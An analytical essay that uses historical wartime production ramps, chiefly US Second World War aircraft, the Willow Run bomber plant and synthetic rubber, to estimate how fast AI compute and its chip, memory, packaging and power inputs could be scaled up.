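# Wartime production ramps as evidence on how fast AI compute could be built

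## What a production ramp is and what AI compute is made of

A production ramp is the rise in a product's output, per month or per year, from a starting level to a peak. A car factory goes through a small ramp when it starts making a new model. Wars and epidemics have brought much larger ones. During the Second World War, the United States raised its output of aircraft, ships and synthetic rubber many times over within a few years, and since 2020 governments have paid for steep increases in the production of vaccines and artillery shells. The usual trigger is a demand shock, a sudden jump in how much buyers want and will pay for.

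AI companies are now in a production ramp. AI compute is the total calculating capacity of installed AI chips and the power to run them. It can grow only as fast as people make the chips, house them and supply the electricity. Yearly spending on chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. How fast could AI compute grow if a state or a rich industry paid whatever it took, and how much can we learn about that from past ramps?

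In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) collected growth rates from six military ramps as a guide to how fast robot production could grow. They note that robot production could grow faster than these ramps, because demand for machines that can do most manual work could exceed any wartime order in economic size. But it could also grow more slowly, because a company, however rich, cannot order a whole industry to change what it makes, as a government at war can.

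### Measuring the speed of a ramp

The annual multiplier is output in one year divided by output the year before. If a country makes 1,000 shells one year and 1,700 the next, the multiplier is 1.7x. The same growth can also be put as a doubling time, the number of months in which output doubles:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual multiplier)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes steady growth. If output rises by a factor *m* in 12 months, it rises by *m* to the power *t*/12 in *t* months, and setting that equal to 2 gives the doubling time *t*. A multiplier of 2.8x means output doubles about every 8 months, and 1.7x about every 16. The gap in output between these two rates widens quickly, as the last column below shows. The military rates come from Denain and Rivière, and the AI rate comes from Epoch AI.

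| Output | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Growth if the rate held for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7x | 16 months | 5x |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.9x | 13 months | 7x |
| AI computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months | 16x |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8x | 8 months | 22x |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65x | 5 months | 100x |

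Assuming steady exponential growth is questionable for production ramps. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* defends the assumption as a baseline for AI because growth is exponential whenever it is proportional to what already exists. A ramp may grow this way for a while, but it ends at a peak when the buyer has enough or some input runs out, so a doubling time describes only part of the ramp.

The multiplier also leaves out the lag, which is the time from the decision to fund a program to either its first output or its peak output. Those two points can be years apart. A lag can outweigh faster growth for years. An industry whose output stays flat for two years while it waits for new factories, then triples every year, would take until the sixth year to catch up with one that started at the same output and doubled every year.

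US fighter output grew 1.25x a year before the shock and 2.8x a year after it, so a forecast for AI compute could use either the 2.8x growth rate or the acceleration, a factor of about 2.2. Denain and Rivière use the acceleration, which they put at 1.4 to 2.2 across their most comparable cases. The choice matters a lot because AI compute is already growing 2.5x a year. Growth of 2.8x would be barely faster, while an acceleration of 2.2 would mean about 5.5x a year. Using 2.8x seems safer, because AI chips have arguably had their shock already. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly 6x a year in 2023 before settling at the present pace.

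### Small bases, units and stocks

Growth rates are nearly always high when production starts from a tiny base. Suppose a workshop builds 10 machines one year and 100 the next, while an established industry goes from 10,000 to 15,000. The workshop's output grew 10x and the industry's 1.5x, but the industry raised its annual output by 5,000 machines and the workshop by only 90. Robot production shows the same pattern. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and about 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling about every eight years. They think the humanoid rate is probably anomalous and trust the rate for four-legged robots more, which have a larger base and whose output doubles every ten months.

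Counting output by calendar year can inflate the figure further. A plant that opens in July and makes 100 units a month from its first day delivers 600 in that calendar year and 1,200 in the next. The annual multiplier is 2x, though monthly output has not grown. Of the rates in the table, the one for synthetic rubber is the most likely to be inflated in these ways, because the industry started from almost nothing.

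Measured growth also depends on the unit. If a factory made 100 one-ton training planes, then switched to making 150 three-ton bombers, its output would grow 1.5x in number of aircraft and 4.5x in weight. If the price per ton fell by a third over the same period, output would grow 3x in value. All three figures are correct, but one country's growth in tons can't be meaningfully compared with another's growth in number of aircraft.

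The usual unit for AI chips is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia processor that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these ratings.

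The number of chips shipped and their computing power in H100-equivalents can grow at different rates, even within a single quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPUs by about 65% in units, while the computing power shipped doubled because the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. Spending can also grow more slowly than compute. In 2025 the largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70%, while the world's AI compute roughly tripled, on Epoch AI's figures.

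This makes the 2.5x for AI compute and the 2.8x for fighter planes less alike than they look. Part of the AI figure comes from better chip design, which can raise computing power without another factory. Newer chips often carry much more memory, which offsets some of that saving. Still, the growth in physical goods behind the AI figure, which is the kind of growth the wartime cases measure, is probably well below 2.5x a year.

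A flow is what factories make in a year, and a stock is everything installed so far. Suppose a new industry makes 100 units in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third. Its yearly output doubles each time, while the installed total goes from 100 to 300 to 700, growing 3x and then 2.3x. If output then stays at 400, its yearly multiplier drops to 1x, but the total still rises to 1,100, a gain of 57%. So AI compute could keep growing for years after chip production stopped growing.

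When output has grown at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, and older purchases make up little of it. If sales grow 2.5x a year, the last two years' sales make up 84% of everything ever sold. AI compute is close to that state. In 2025 the world stock tripled, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. By the same estimate, about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips take time to deliver and install. If that takes one quarter, about 16 million were running; if it takes two, about 12 million were.

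### Where extra output comes from

Factories can raise output in four ways, and they differ in how soon they work and how long they last.

The quickest way to raise output is to run existing plants harder, with more shifts and longer weeks. *Reviving the Arsenal of Democracy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists spare capacity in existing factories as the first thing to check before a surge, and using it is generally the cheapest option. In *Learning by Necessity*, the economist Ilzetzki (2023) compared the hours each US aircraft plant worked with the hours it would have worked if its busiest shift had run around the clock. For the median plant, this ratio peaked at 52% at the end of 1942, compared with a normal level of around 35%. That increase would raise output by at most half. A plant can make this gain only once, and a factory that already runs day and night cannot make it at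 all.

Conversion means moving existing factories, workers or materials from one product to another, as when car makers switched to making tanks. It saves the time needed to put up a building, but refitting the building still takes time. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles, according to Denain and Rivière. Something similar can happen in chipmaking without any refitting, when an AI company outbids a phone maker for capacity on the same production line. Conversion can continue only while there are suitable factories, workers or materials left to convert.

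New factories don't have this limit, but they take months or years to build. Tesla began trial production of cars in Shanghai 8 months after breaking ground. Denain and Rivière treat 6 to 9 months as the minimum for China when money is not a constraint, and expect equivalent projects in most Western countries to take two years or more. Ilzetzki found that investment spending in the wartime aircraft industry was associated with more factory floor space about nine months later.

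The remaining source is learning. Labor or cost per unit tends to fall as workers and managers gain experience with a product, which economists call the learning curve. Ilzetzki's data can be used to roughly separate learning, in a broad sense, from growth in size. From January 1942 to the wartime peak, hours worked and floor space in use both grew to about 2.5 times their starting level, while the number of aircraft grew to about 3.5 times. Most of the rise therefore came from more labor and space, and a factor of roughly 1.4 came from producing more aircraft per hour worked and per unit of floor space. Measured by weight, the productivity gain was far larger, around 250%, so the split depends on the unit. Experience may not explain the whole gain, because the plants also adopted assembly-line methods and passed work to subcontractors.

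The gains from these sources multiply. A factory that raises output 1.5x through longer hours, 2x through new floor space and 1.3x through learning ends up producing 3.9x as much. But the longer hours may come within weeks and the floor space a year later, so growth in the first months of a ramp is a poor guide to later growth, which may be faster or slower.

### What a working AI cluster needs

An AI chip starts as a logic wafer, a disc of silicon on which a fab (a chip factory) prints the circuits that do the calculating. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the wafers for nearly all leading AI chips. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor hold data and feed it to the processor at high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts HBM at about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips at the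 end of 2025. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks. TSMC's process, called CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This produces a working chip, but it cannot be used on its own.

Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, with ordinary processors and networking equipment, and stack the servers in racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI processors in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a data center built for other work. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to flow through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers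 outside the building release the heat into the air. The building is also specialized. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, takes a few thousand construction workers around two years to build.

The last component is electric power, which comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both. The Abilene site needs about as much power as the city of Seattle. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI doubles the rated power of the chips to estimate the power needed by the whole facility, since servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. By that rule, a million H100s, rated at 700 watts each, would need about 1.4 gigawatts.

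A cluster needs all of these together, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Suppose suppliers can provide processors for 1,000 chips this year, memory for 600, packaging for 800, and servers, buildings and power for 900. The year's output is 600 working chips. Doubling the supply of processors would not raise output, and doubling the memory would raise it only to 800, because packaging would then be the scarcest input. Denain and Rivière found the same pattern in robots. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year but only about 3 million of a certain precision gearbox, and a humanoid needs six of those gearboxes, which caps output at about 500,000 humanoids a year until gearbox production increases.

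In practice the proportions can vary somewhat. Designers can use less of a scarce part, and buyers can bid it away from other industries. Bidding could work for processors, because the four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's count. It would help much less with HBM and advanced packaging, which already go almost entirely into AI chips. The main bottleneck has moved from packaging to memory since late 2024. Extra money would buy more processors fairly soon, but more memory only once its makers had added production lines. A fast historical ramp in one product is good evidence about AI compute only if the slowest of these inputs could have kept up with it.

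## US military aircraft production, 1939 to 1944

Few wartime ramps have monthly records as good as those for US aircraft. A warplane, like an AI cluster, is no use until all its main parts arrive: the airframe (body, wings and tail), engines, propellers and instruments.

Most of the table below comes from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a statistical record kept by the Army Air Forces, the forerunner of the US Air Force. It counts a plane when the armed forces accept it from the factory. The record starts in 1940, so the 1939 figure comes from the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945). The weights leave out spare parts.

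| Year | Military aircraft | Annual multiplier | Airframe weight, million pounds | Annual multiplier | Average pounds per plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2.8x | 23 | – | 3,800 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2x | 81 | 3.5x | 4,200 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5x | 276 | 3.4x | 5,800 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8x | 654 | 2.4x | 7,700 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1x | 961 | 1.5x | 10,100 |

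From 1940 to 1944, the number of planes produced per year grew 16-fold and their total weight grew 42-fold. Weight grew faster because factories shifted from light, simple training planes to heavy bombers. Training planes fell from almost half of output in 1941 to 8% in 1944, while heavy bomber production rose from 61 in 1940 to 15,173 in 1944. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, treats weight as a more accurate index of production than the number of planes. It probably is, though weight would also rise if factories switched to bigger planes that took less work per pound.

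Production by weight grew an average of 2.5x a year over those four years, about the current growth rate of AI computing power. Fighter production grew 2.6x in 1941 and more slowly in every later year. Denain and Rivière give 2.8x for fighters, which is higher than any of these rates, so their period probably includes growth from the much smaller output of 1939 or earlier.

### What the 1939 figures count

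Published figures for US output in 1939 range from 921 planes to almost 6,000. The Aircraft Industries Association lists 2,141 military aircraft, including those for foreign buyers, and 3,715 civil aircraft, excluding exports. These total 5,856, which is consistent with the "fewer than 6,000 planes" in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The American Aerospace Industry During World War II*. Harr's 1965 article *Industry and World War II* puts military output slightly higher, at 2,250.

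Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives the lowest number, 921 "warplanes", without defining the term. The number may cover only combat planes, which made up about half of military output in 1940, or only planes for the US armed forces, and it is consistent with either.

The growth rate depends heavily on which 1939 baseline is used. Factories made about 96,000 planes in 1944, almost all of them military. That is 105 times 921, 45 times 2,141 and 16 times 5,856, which over five years means growth of 2.5x, 2.1x or 1.8x a year. Of these, 2.1x is the best estimate for military production, since it compares military aircraft with military aircraft.

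A similar problem affects the common estimate that the weight of output rose about 64-fold from 1939 to 1944. That is six doublings in 60 months, or one every ten months (2.3x a year). But the estimate implies an output of about 15 million pounds in 1939, or 7,000 pounds for each military plane. This is nearly twice the average for 1940, so the 1939 weight probably includes civil aircraft. The official series from 1940 to 1944 is safer to use, and it gives a doubling time of about nine months.

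### How growth slowed as the base grew

Comparing the same month in successive years shows the slowdown more clearly than yearly totals do.

| Month | Aircraft | Growth over 12 months | Airframe weight, million pounds | Growth over 12 months | Weight added over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1940 | 838 | – | 3.2 | – | – |
| December 1941 | 2,464 | 2.9x | 12.3 | 3.8x | 9.1 |
| December 1942 | 5,489 | 2.2x | 35.7 | 2.9x | 23.5 |
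| December 1943 | 8,781 | 1.6x | 74.7 | 2.1x | 38.9 |

The doubling time for output by weight rose from 6 months in 1941 to 8 in 1942 and 11 in 1943. Yet the factories added more weight to their monthly output each year than the year before. A falling growth rate is therefore weak evidence that an industry has hit a physical limit.

Between the end of 1941 and December 1943, output grew faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. If it had kept growing 3.8x a year, it would have reached 180 million pounds in December 1943, about 2.4 times the true figure. If the industry had instead added another 9.1 million pounds each year, output would have reached only 30 million, too low by almost the same factor.

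Monthly production peaked at 9,086 planes in March 1944, and the total weight of planes produced peaked two months later. The government began to cut production that spring because the factories were making more planes than the armed forces could use, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The 1.1x multiplier for 1944 is therefore weak evidence of how many planes the industry could have made.

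### Roosevelt's targets

In May 1940, as Germany invaded France, President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (Correll 2013) recounts that critics ridiculed this as a fantasy. The wartime general manager of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney later recalled, in Harr's article, that the industry at first did not know whether Roosevelt meant a yearly rate or a total. Monthly output first reached an annual rate of 50,000 in August 1942, and the total for the preceding 12 months passed 50,000 in February 1943.

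After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Roosevelt set targets of 60,000 planes for 1942 and 125,000 for 1943. The industry delivered 79% of the 1942 target and 68% of the 1943 target. Part of the 1943 shortfall was due to heavier planes. If planes had stayed at their 1942 average weight, the same total weight produced in 1943 would have amounted to about 113,000 planes, still below the target.

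Production planners did better than Roosevelt. In June 1940 the Army's chief of staff estimated that the Army would need up to 36,000 planes a year by April 1942, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history. In April 1942 factories delivered 2,994 planes of the types the Army was responsible for, a rate of 35,900 a year, although some of these went to allies. Three weeks after Pearl Harbor, a production office in Washington set a goal of more than 66,000 planes a year by 1944, and the industry exceeded it a year early. The planners' numbers were about right or too low, while Roosevelt's for 1942 and 1943 were too high by 26% and 46%, though a president may set a target to push an industry rather than to predict its output.

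### Workers, floor space and subcontractors

Most of the extra output came from adding workers and buildings. Levenson (1944) compiled employment figures for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*. Airframe plants had about 59,000 workers in January 1940 and 936,000 at their peak in November 1943. Engine plant employment grew from 16,000 to 340,000. The whole industry, including subcontractors and parts suppliers, grew from at most 100,000 workers to 2.1 million.

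Airframe plants added a net 7,000 workers a month in 1940, 15,000 a month in 1941 and 43,000 a month in the second half of 1942, but only 19,000 a month in 1943. Levenson attributes the slowdown to a tighter labor market and to plants having already filled most of their jobs.

Floor space grew a little less than the workforce. Airframe plants grew from 9.6 million square feet at the start of 1940 to 110 million at the end of 1943, according to the Aircraft Industries Association. Space per worker fell from about 160 square feet to 120, consistent with Ilzetzki's finding that plants ran more and longer shifts. Engine plants grew from 1.7 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 55 million at the end of 1944. The association's count covers only firms with direct government contracts, so the 75 million given in some accounts may include subcontractors.

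The government paid 92% of the $3.8 billion spent on aircraft factories and their equipment from July 1940 to the end of 1944. In the large government-funded airframe plants, land and buildings cost twice as much as machinery. In the engine plants it was the reverse, because an engine plant was essentially a giant machine shop, while an airframe plant was mostly a large assembly hall.

Aircraft companies also subcontracted work to other firms. Subcontractors made perhaps 10% of aircraft by weight in 1940. Levenson estimates their wartime share of airframe production at a fifth, and *The Production Record* puts it at about 30% by weight. Estimates of around half also include licensees, which built another company's design. At first, the aircraft companies were reluctant to subcontract because they feared training future competitors, and many smaller firms preferred to keep making civilian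 goods. That changed once the government restricted civilian production and materials became hard to get without a war contract.

*The Production Record* estimates that from 1940 to 1944 the workforce grew perhaps 16-fold and output by weight, including spare parts, grew 45-fold. Output per worker therefore rose about 2.8-fold, a large gain but much smaller than the growth in the number of workers. This suggests that adding workers contributed more than new production techniques, although the chapter concludes that the techniques mattered most. Its argument is stronger if it means that the industry could not have used so many unskilled workers without assembly lines.

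### Drawings and design changes

Before the war, skilled mechanics built each plane by adjusting parts to fit. They could work from rough drawings because they knew what was missing, but the beginners who filled the new factories could not. When Ford prepared to build the B-24 bomber, drawings existed for only about 80% of the plane, and many contradicted each other. Ford's engineers redrew the whole design, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000.

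The designs also kept changing. Manufacturers asked the government to freeze them, because a production line is efficient only when every plane is the same. But combat revealed faults, and a plane for the desert needed different equipment from one for the Arctic. Even small changes could require a lot of work. According to Harr, a request for more guns on the Wildcat, a Navy fighter, led to over 4,000 engineering orders. Correll reports that the Army ordered 575 major changes in the first year at Ford's B-24 plant at Willow Run.

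To avoid delaying production, factories kept building a basic model, and modification centers made changes to the finished planes. The first center opened in Wyoming in January 1942, and 12 were in operation by July. Workers there added guns, armor, fuel tanks and radios. This could be very inefficient, since they often had to take apart what a factory had just put together. The Army Air Forces waited until the summer of 1944, when output was high enough to risk some delay, to move more of the changes back into the factories.

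Adding together the modification centers and the military depots gives around 120,000 people working on aircraft modification, or an eighth of airframe employment. According to *The Production Record*, the centers had a little over 45,000 workers at their peak, about 5% as many as the airframe plants. The Army's own depots seem to have done 40 to 50% of the modification work at the end of 1943, and two large depots in the European theater, with 28,000 men, spent most of their effort on it. These figures don't support the claim in some accounts that modification centers took 25 to 50% of all the labor spent on building military aircraft, though the higher share may be true of particular planes. In one case workers spent 8,000 hours modifying a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

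The production figures therefore overstate the number of planes ready for combat, because they count each plane when it left the factory. Spare parts were also short, because manufacturers neglected them under pressure to deliver complete planes and the Army had ordered too few. By the summer of 1941, the Army was using about a fifth of its new planes as a source of parts for the others.

### From tools to materials to labor

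The main shortage changed during the ramp. From 1940 to 1942 it was factories and machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. A bomber factory in Omaha was due to have all its tools by January 1942 but had half of them by then. By the end of that year the industry was largely equipped, and materials, especially aluminum, were the bigger problem until the summer of 1943. After that, officials worried most about labor.

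These stages overlapped. Aluminum shortages were already delaying some bombers in early 1941, while most factories were still waiting for tools. The people running the program sometimes disagreed about the bottleneck. In March 1943 the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, Charles E. Wilson, blamed late deliveries mainly on poor management, while the Army Air Forces blamed a lack of materials.

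Wilson had a point, because managers were scarce throughout. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later. One study cited in *The Production Record* found that the time needed to build up management was among the main limits on the speed of the expansion. Money could do little to shorten that time, since very few people had ever run an aircraft factory of that size.

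The evidence for a general labor shortage is weaker. Recruitment was hard. The armed forces took 17 of every 100 aircraft workers in 1942 and 11 in 1943, by Levenson's figures, and companies had to hire 2,100 people in 1942 to gain 1,000. But they could draw on women, who held 40% of airframe jobs by August 1944. Airframe employment fell 18% from its peak, while monthly output by weight stayed above its level when employment peaked. *The Production Record* calls it debatable whether the industry was ever short of workers overall. The main difficulty was finding skilled workers and supervisors.

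### Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union

The table below uses yearly figures from *The Production Record*. Its US total for 1944 is slightly higher than the one above, mainly because it includes pilotless target planes.

| Country | Aircraft, 1939 | Aircraft, 1941 | Aircraft, 1944 | Growth, 1939–44 | Fastest year | Airframe weight with spares, 1944, million pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
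| United States | 2,141 | 19,433 | 96,318 | 45x | 3.2x (1941) | 1,101 |
| Britain | 7,940 | 20,094 | 26,461 | 3.3x | 1.9x (1940) | 209 |
| Germany | 8,295 | 11,776 | 39,807 | 4.8x | 1.6x (1943) | 175 |
| Japan | 4,467 | 5,088 | 28,180 | 6.3x | 1.9x (1943) | about 100 |
| Soviet Union | – | – | about 40,000 | – | – | at most 200 |

The Soviet figures are rough. The number of planes comes from a speech by Stalin, and the weight is a guess based on that number.

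US output grew faster than British and German output partly because Britain and Germany had already expanded by 1939, when each made almost four times as many planes as the United States. In a fairer comparison, from similar starting levels, US output still grew faster than German output. It grew 2.1x a year from 1941 to 1943, starting at 19,433 planes, while German output grew 1.6x a year from 1942 to 1944, starting at 15,556.

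The difference is much greater by weight. US output rose eightfold in those two years and German output only 1.8-fold, because Germany was turning to small fighters to defend itself against bombing. Acquisition Talk's *Aircraft production during WWII* (2020), quoting the historian Irving Holley, notes that a heavy bomber needed up to four times as many engines and propellers as a fighter. In Britain, the number of planes produced rose by only a third from 1941 to 1944, but their total weight grew about 2.4-fold because the average plane nearly doubled in weight.

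The US case is still unusual after these corrections. American factories were not under threat of bombing, and the country had a huge car industry to draw on. A forecaster who treats the US rate as typical of war production is using the fastest rate among the four countries with yearly records.

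## How long it took from funding to peak output

The growth rates for US aircraft leave out the time it took to bring new factories into operation. A new assembly plant took an average of 18 months from the start of construction to its first acceptable plane and another 13 months to reach full operation, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Some plants took three and a half years.

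Before construction began, Congress had to vote the money, and the government had to agree on a contract with a company. Then builders put up the plant, toolmakers equipped it, and workers made the first plane. Output then rose to a steady volume and finally to its peak. Money shortened some of these steps a lot and others hardly at all.

At the time of Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-plane factories authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Yet military aircraft output grew 3.2x in 1941. Older plants accounted for nearly all of that growth, many of them after adding floor space. The growth in 1941 is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an industry can expand once it needs new factories.

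Engine plants reached full operation in 23 months on average, sooner than assembly plants, which surprised the experts. Converting a car-engine factory took about as long as building a new engine plant, because making the special machinery took as long as putting up the building. All these averages leave out failures such as a New Orleans plant that cost more than $23 million and delivered two cargo planes before the war ended.

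### From appropriation to contract

By early July 1940, about seven weeks after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes a year, Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes. But about 100 days after the call, the government had signed contracts for only 343 combat planes.

The aircraft companies were refusing to sign contracts. On 28 June Congress had cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and the companies argued that they could not predict wages and material prices well enough to accept the lower limit. They also wanted to deduct the cost of new factories from their taxable income over less than the existing 16 to 20 years. Over 20 years, a company could deduct $0.5 million a year for a $10 million factory. If orders stopped after five years, it would have a factory it did not need and $7.5 million still to deduct. In early October Congress replaced the profit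 limit with a tax on excess profits and allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new factories within five years.

This dispute lasted three months but probably delayed the ramp by less than that. The main manufacturers agreed at the end of July to start expanding, and in mid-August the War Department let them buy tools and materials before they had contracts. British orders were also keeping the factories busy, which is one reason some companies were in no hurry to sign with their own government.

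### The Defense Plant Corporation

Even with the new tax rules, many companies and banks would not risk their own money on factories that might be useless after the war, so the government took over the risk. It usually built a plant through the Defense Plant Corporation, kept ownership and leased the plant to a company to run. The company did not have to borrow for the building, and the plant went back to the government at the end of the lease. By February 1941, federal funding for new plants was almost ten times private investment.

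The corporation belonged to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lender that had helped rescue the banks in the 1930s. Congress let the RFC borrow on the government's credit up to a generous limit (Field 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*), so the RFC could often pay for a factory without waiting for Congress to vote the money.

Money also sped up construction. After Pearl Harbor, the Army Air Forces paid for builders to work around the clock. But money did much less to shorten the time from the first plane to full output. The government signed contracts for four bomber plants in Omaha, Tulsa, Fort Worth and Kansas City in February and March 1941. In December 1942, about 21 months later, they were running at 20% of capacity or less.

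### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the best-known example of a slow start. The government first wanted it to make 100 sets of B-24 bomber parts a month for other companies to assemble. In 1941 the government raised the target to 150 sets and 200 complete planes a month, which required a plant about three times as large.

Most of the dates below come from *Chronology*, a list of events at Willow Run. The output figures for 1942 and 1943 come from an article by Sherman in a local newspaper.

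| Date | Event | Months since letter of intent |
|---|---|---|
| February 1941 | Army sends Ford a letter of intent | 0 |
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 2 |
| September 1942 | First B-24 | 19 |
| December 1942 | 56 planes built so far | 22 |
| January 1943 | 31 planes in the month | 23 |
| June 1943 | 190 planes in the month | 28 |
| March to August 1944 | Peak of 428 to 453 planes a month | 37–42 |

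Sources disagree about when output peaked. *Chronology* puts the peak in March 1944. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum's history of the factory, reports 453 planes in April, and the official history gives a peak of 428 in August. The April figure may include sets of parts as well as complete planes. The monthly figures for 1943 probably do too, since the official history implies that only about 1,300 complete planes had been built by the end of that year.

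Ford delivered its first plane 17 months after breaking ground, slightly faster than the average for a new assembly plant. It then fell behind, reaching peak output 35 to 40 months after groundbreaking, while the average plant reached full operation in 31. In September 1943, Army officials were worried enough to suggest that the government take over the plant's management.

The museum blames the delay mainly on the government's constant design changes. The Encyclopedia of Detroit says changes were harder because Ford used steel dies, the heavy molds that shape metal parts. The two explanations fit together, because Ford had chosen tools that made one design very quickly but were slow to alter. According to Sherman, a single fixture did in hours the center-wing work that took the B-24's original maker 19 days. These tools raised the plant's eventual output but probably also lengthened the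 wait for it.

Hiring workers early did not solve this. The plant had 22,435 employees in June 1942, before it had made any planes, and employment peaked at 42,506 a year later. By June 1944 it had only 28,411 employees, but output was more than twice as high as in June 1943. Some of the difference came from subcontracting, which Ford agreed to in April 1943.

Housing was also slow. The plant was far from Detroit, and some workers camped nearby until the police evicted them in August 1942. The government had announced 6,000 permanent homes that May, then cut the number to 2,500 and switched to temporary buildings. The first dormitories opened in February 1943 and the first family apartments that August, almost a year after the plant's first bomber.

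Willow Run's output might have kept rising. In September 1944 Ford was planning to build 650 planes a month, but the government cut its orders because it now wanted the larger B-29. The date of the peak therefore depended partly on demand.

### Synthetic rubber

In a chemical plant, output depends less on assembly speed than on whether the process works at full scale. The United States made almost no synthetic rubber before the war, but German chemists had already developed one suitable for tires, and Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights through a patent-sharing agreement, according to *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1959). The American version, GR-S, was three parts butadiene to one part styrene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but they had little experience making butadiene because it had no other commercial use.

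The government had a plan for rubber factories, based on Standard Oil's design, by November 1940. In February 1941 Jesse Jones, who oversaw the RFC, canceled it as a waste of money outside an emergency, even though the RFC was paying for aircraft factories. In May 1941 the RFC signed contracts with the four main rubber companies for capacity of 40,000 long tons a year (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), according to Hucks (1947) of the Office of Rubber Reserve. But by Pearl Harbor no one had started building a butadiene plant.

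Japan then conquered Southeast Asia and cut off 97% of the US supply of natural rubber. In the first half of 1942 the government raised planned capacity to 805,000 tons a year, 705,000 of it GR-S. The program eventually had 51 plants, which cost about $700 million to build. The output figures below come from PSLC, a teaching site on polymer science.

| Year | GR-S, long tons | Annual multiplier |
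|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | – |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49x |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7x |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1x |

The 49x increase is so large mostly because the base was tiny. With the base of 3,271 tons given in ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008), it would be 56x. The average of 4.65x a year that Denain and Rivière report for synthetic rubber doesn't describe any of these years well. They also say that the industry took four years to build from near zero, which fits if the count runs from the contracts of May 1941 to 1945.

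The program fell far behind schedule. In September 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee, which Roosevelt had appointed to review it, recommended keeping the existing plans and adding 140,000 tons of GR-S capacity. By Solo's account, the committee called for 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all types in 1943, and the plants made 217,235. Even in the spring of 1943, the official in charge expected 254,000 tons for the year (Time, *Rubber Toward a Triumph*), which was 17% too high.

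The program missed its 1943 target by almost two-thirds, but it ran about a year late at most, since the 1944 output of GR-S alone was above the 1943 target for all types. When output is rising this steeply, a delay of several months can eliminate most of a year's production.

Butadiene caused most of the delay. Standard Oil's design made it entirely from petroleum. The government later added plants that made it from alcohol, a simpler process already used in other countries. The three large alcohol plants all opened in 1943, while the three largest petroleum plants started production in 1944. Alcohol supplied 82% of the butadiene in 1943. The alcohol plants eventually ran at about twice their rated capacity, while one petroleum plant never got above 60% of its rated capacity in 1944.

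More money did not make an untested process work. The 1943 target for butyl, another type of rubber, was 60,000 tons, but Standard Oil made 1,373. Its engineers did not settle on a satisfactory design until June 1944. Several plants that used second-hand equipment to save time had to shut down to replace it.

Solo and Field both think an alcohol-based program would have been faster. They are probably right about the war years, although petroleum was cheaper in the long run. Chemistry explains less of the difference in speed than the comparison suggests, because the petroleum plants were also competing with the aviation fuel program for equipment.

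By 1944 the country had more synthetic rubber than it could use, because most products still needed some natural rubber mixed in and stocks of natural rubber were running out. The 1.1x growth in 1945, like the growth in aircraft output in 1944, therefore probably understates how much the plants could have increased output.

### The British and French head start

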